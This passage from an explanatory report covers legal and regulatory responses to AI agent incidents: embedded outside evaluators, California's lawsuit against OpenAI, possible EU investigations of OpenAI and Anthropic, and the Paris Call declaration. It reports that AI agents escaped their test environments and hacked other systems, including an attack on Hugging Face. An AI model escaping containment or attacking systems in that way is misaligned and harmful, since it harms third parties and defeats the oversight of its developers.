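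None of these evaluators says embedding is enough by itself. AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes it as a complement to public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, and Transluce says much the same about its own pilot.

### Lawsuits, investigations and another declaration

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its evaluators. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In judging reasonable care, a court may have to decide whether OpenAI's testing was safe. Discussions of AI and negligence usually ask instead whether a developer tested enough before releasing a product.

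Under the T.J. Hooper rule, a court could consider how other developers contained their agents and still find that the whole industry had been careless. If several developers adopt embedded evaluators, a plaintiff in such a case can argue that a careful company would have done so too. An evaluator's report could also become evidence against the company that let the evaluator in, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to restrict what evaluators may publish.

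The European Commission may open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters summarised. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside EU law. If they are right, the law would cover a model once it was on sale but not during testing, when these agents hacked other systems, and evaluators invited in by the companies would be almost the only outsiders monitoring that stage.

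On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", a phrase the Frontier Model Forum had also used in its advice on outside assessment. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, notes that the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Meta and Google did not sign, although Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had joined the calls for embedded evaluators two months earlier.
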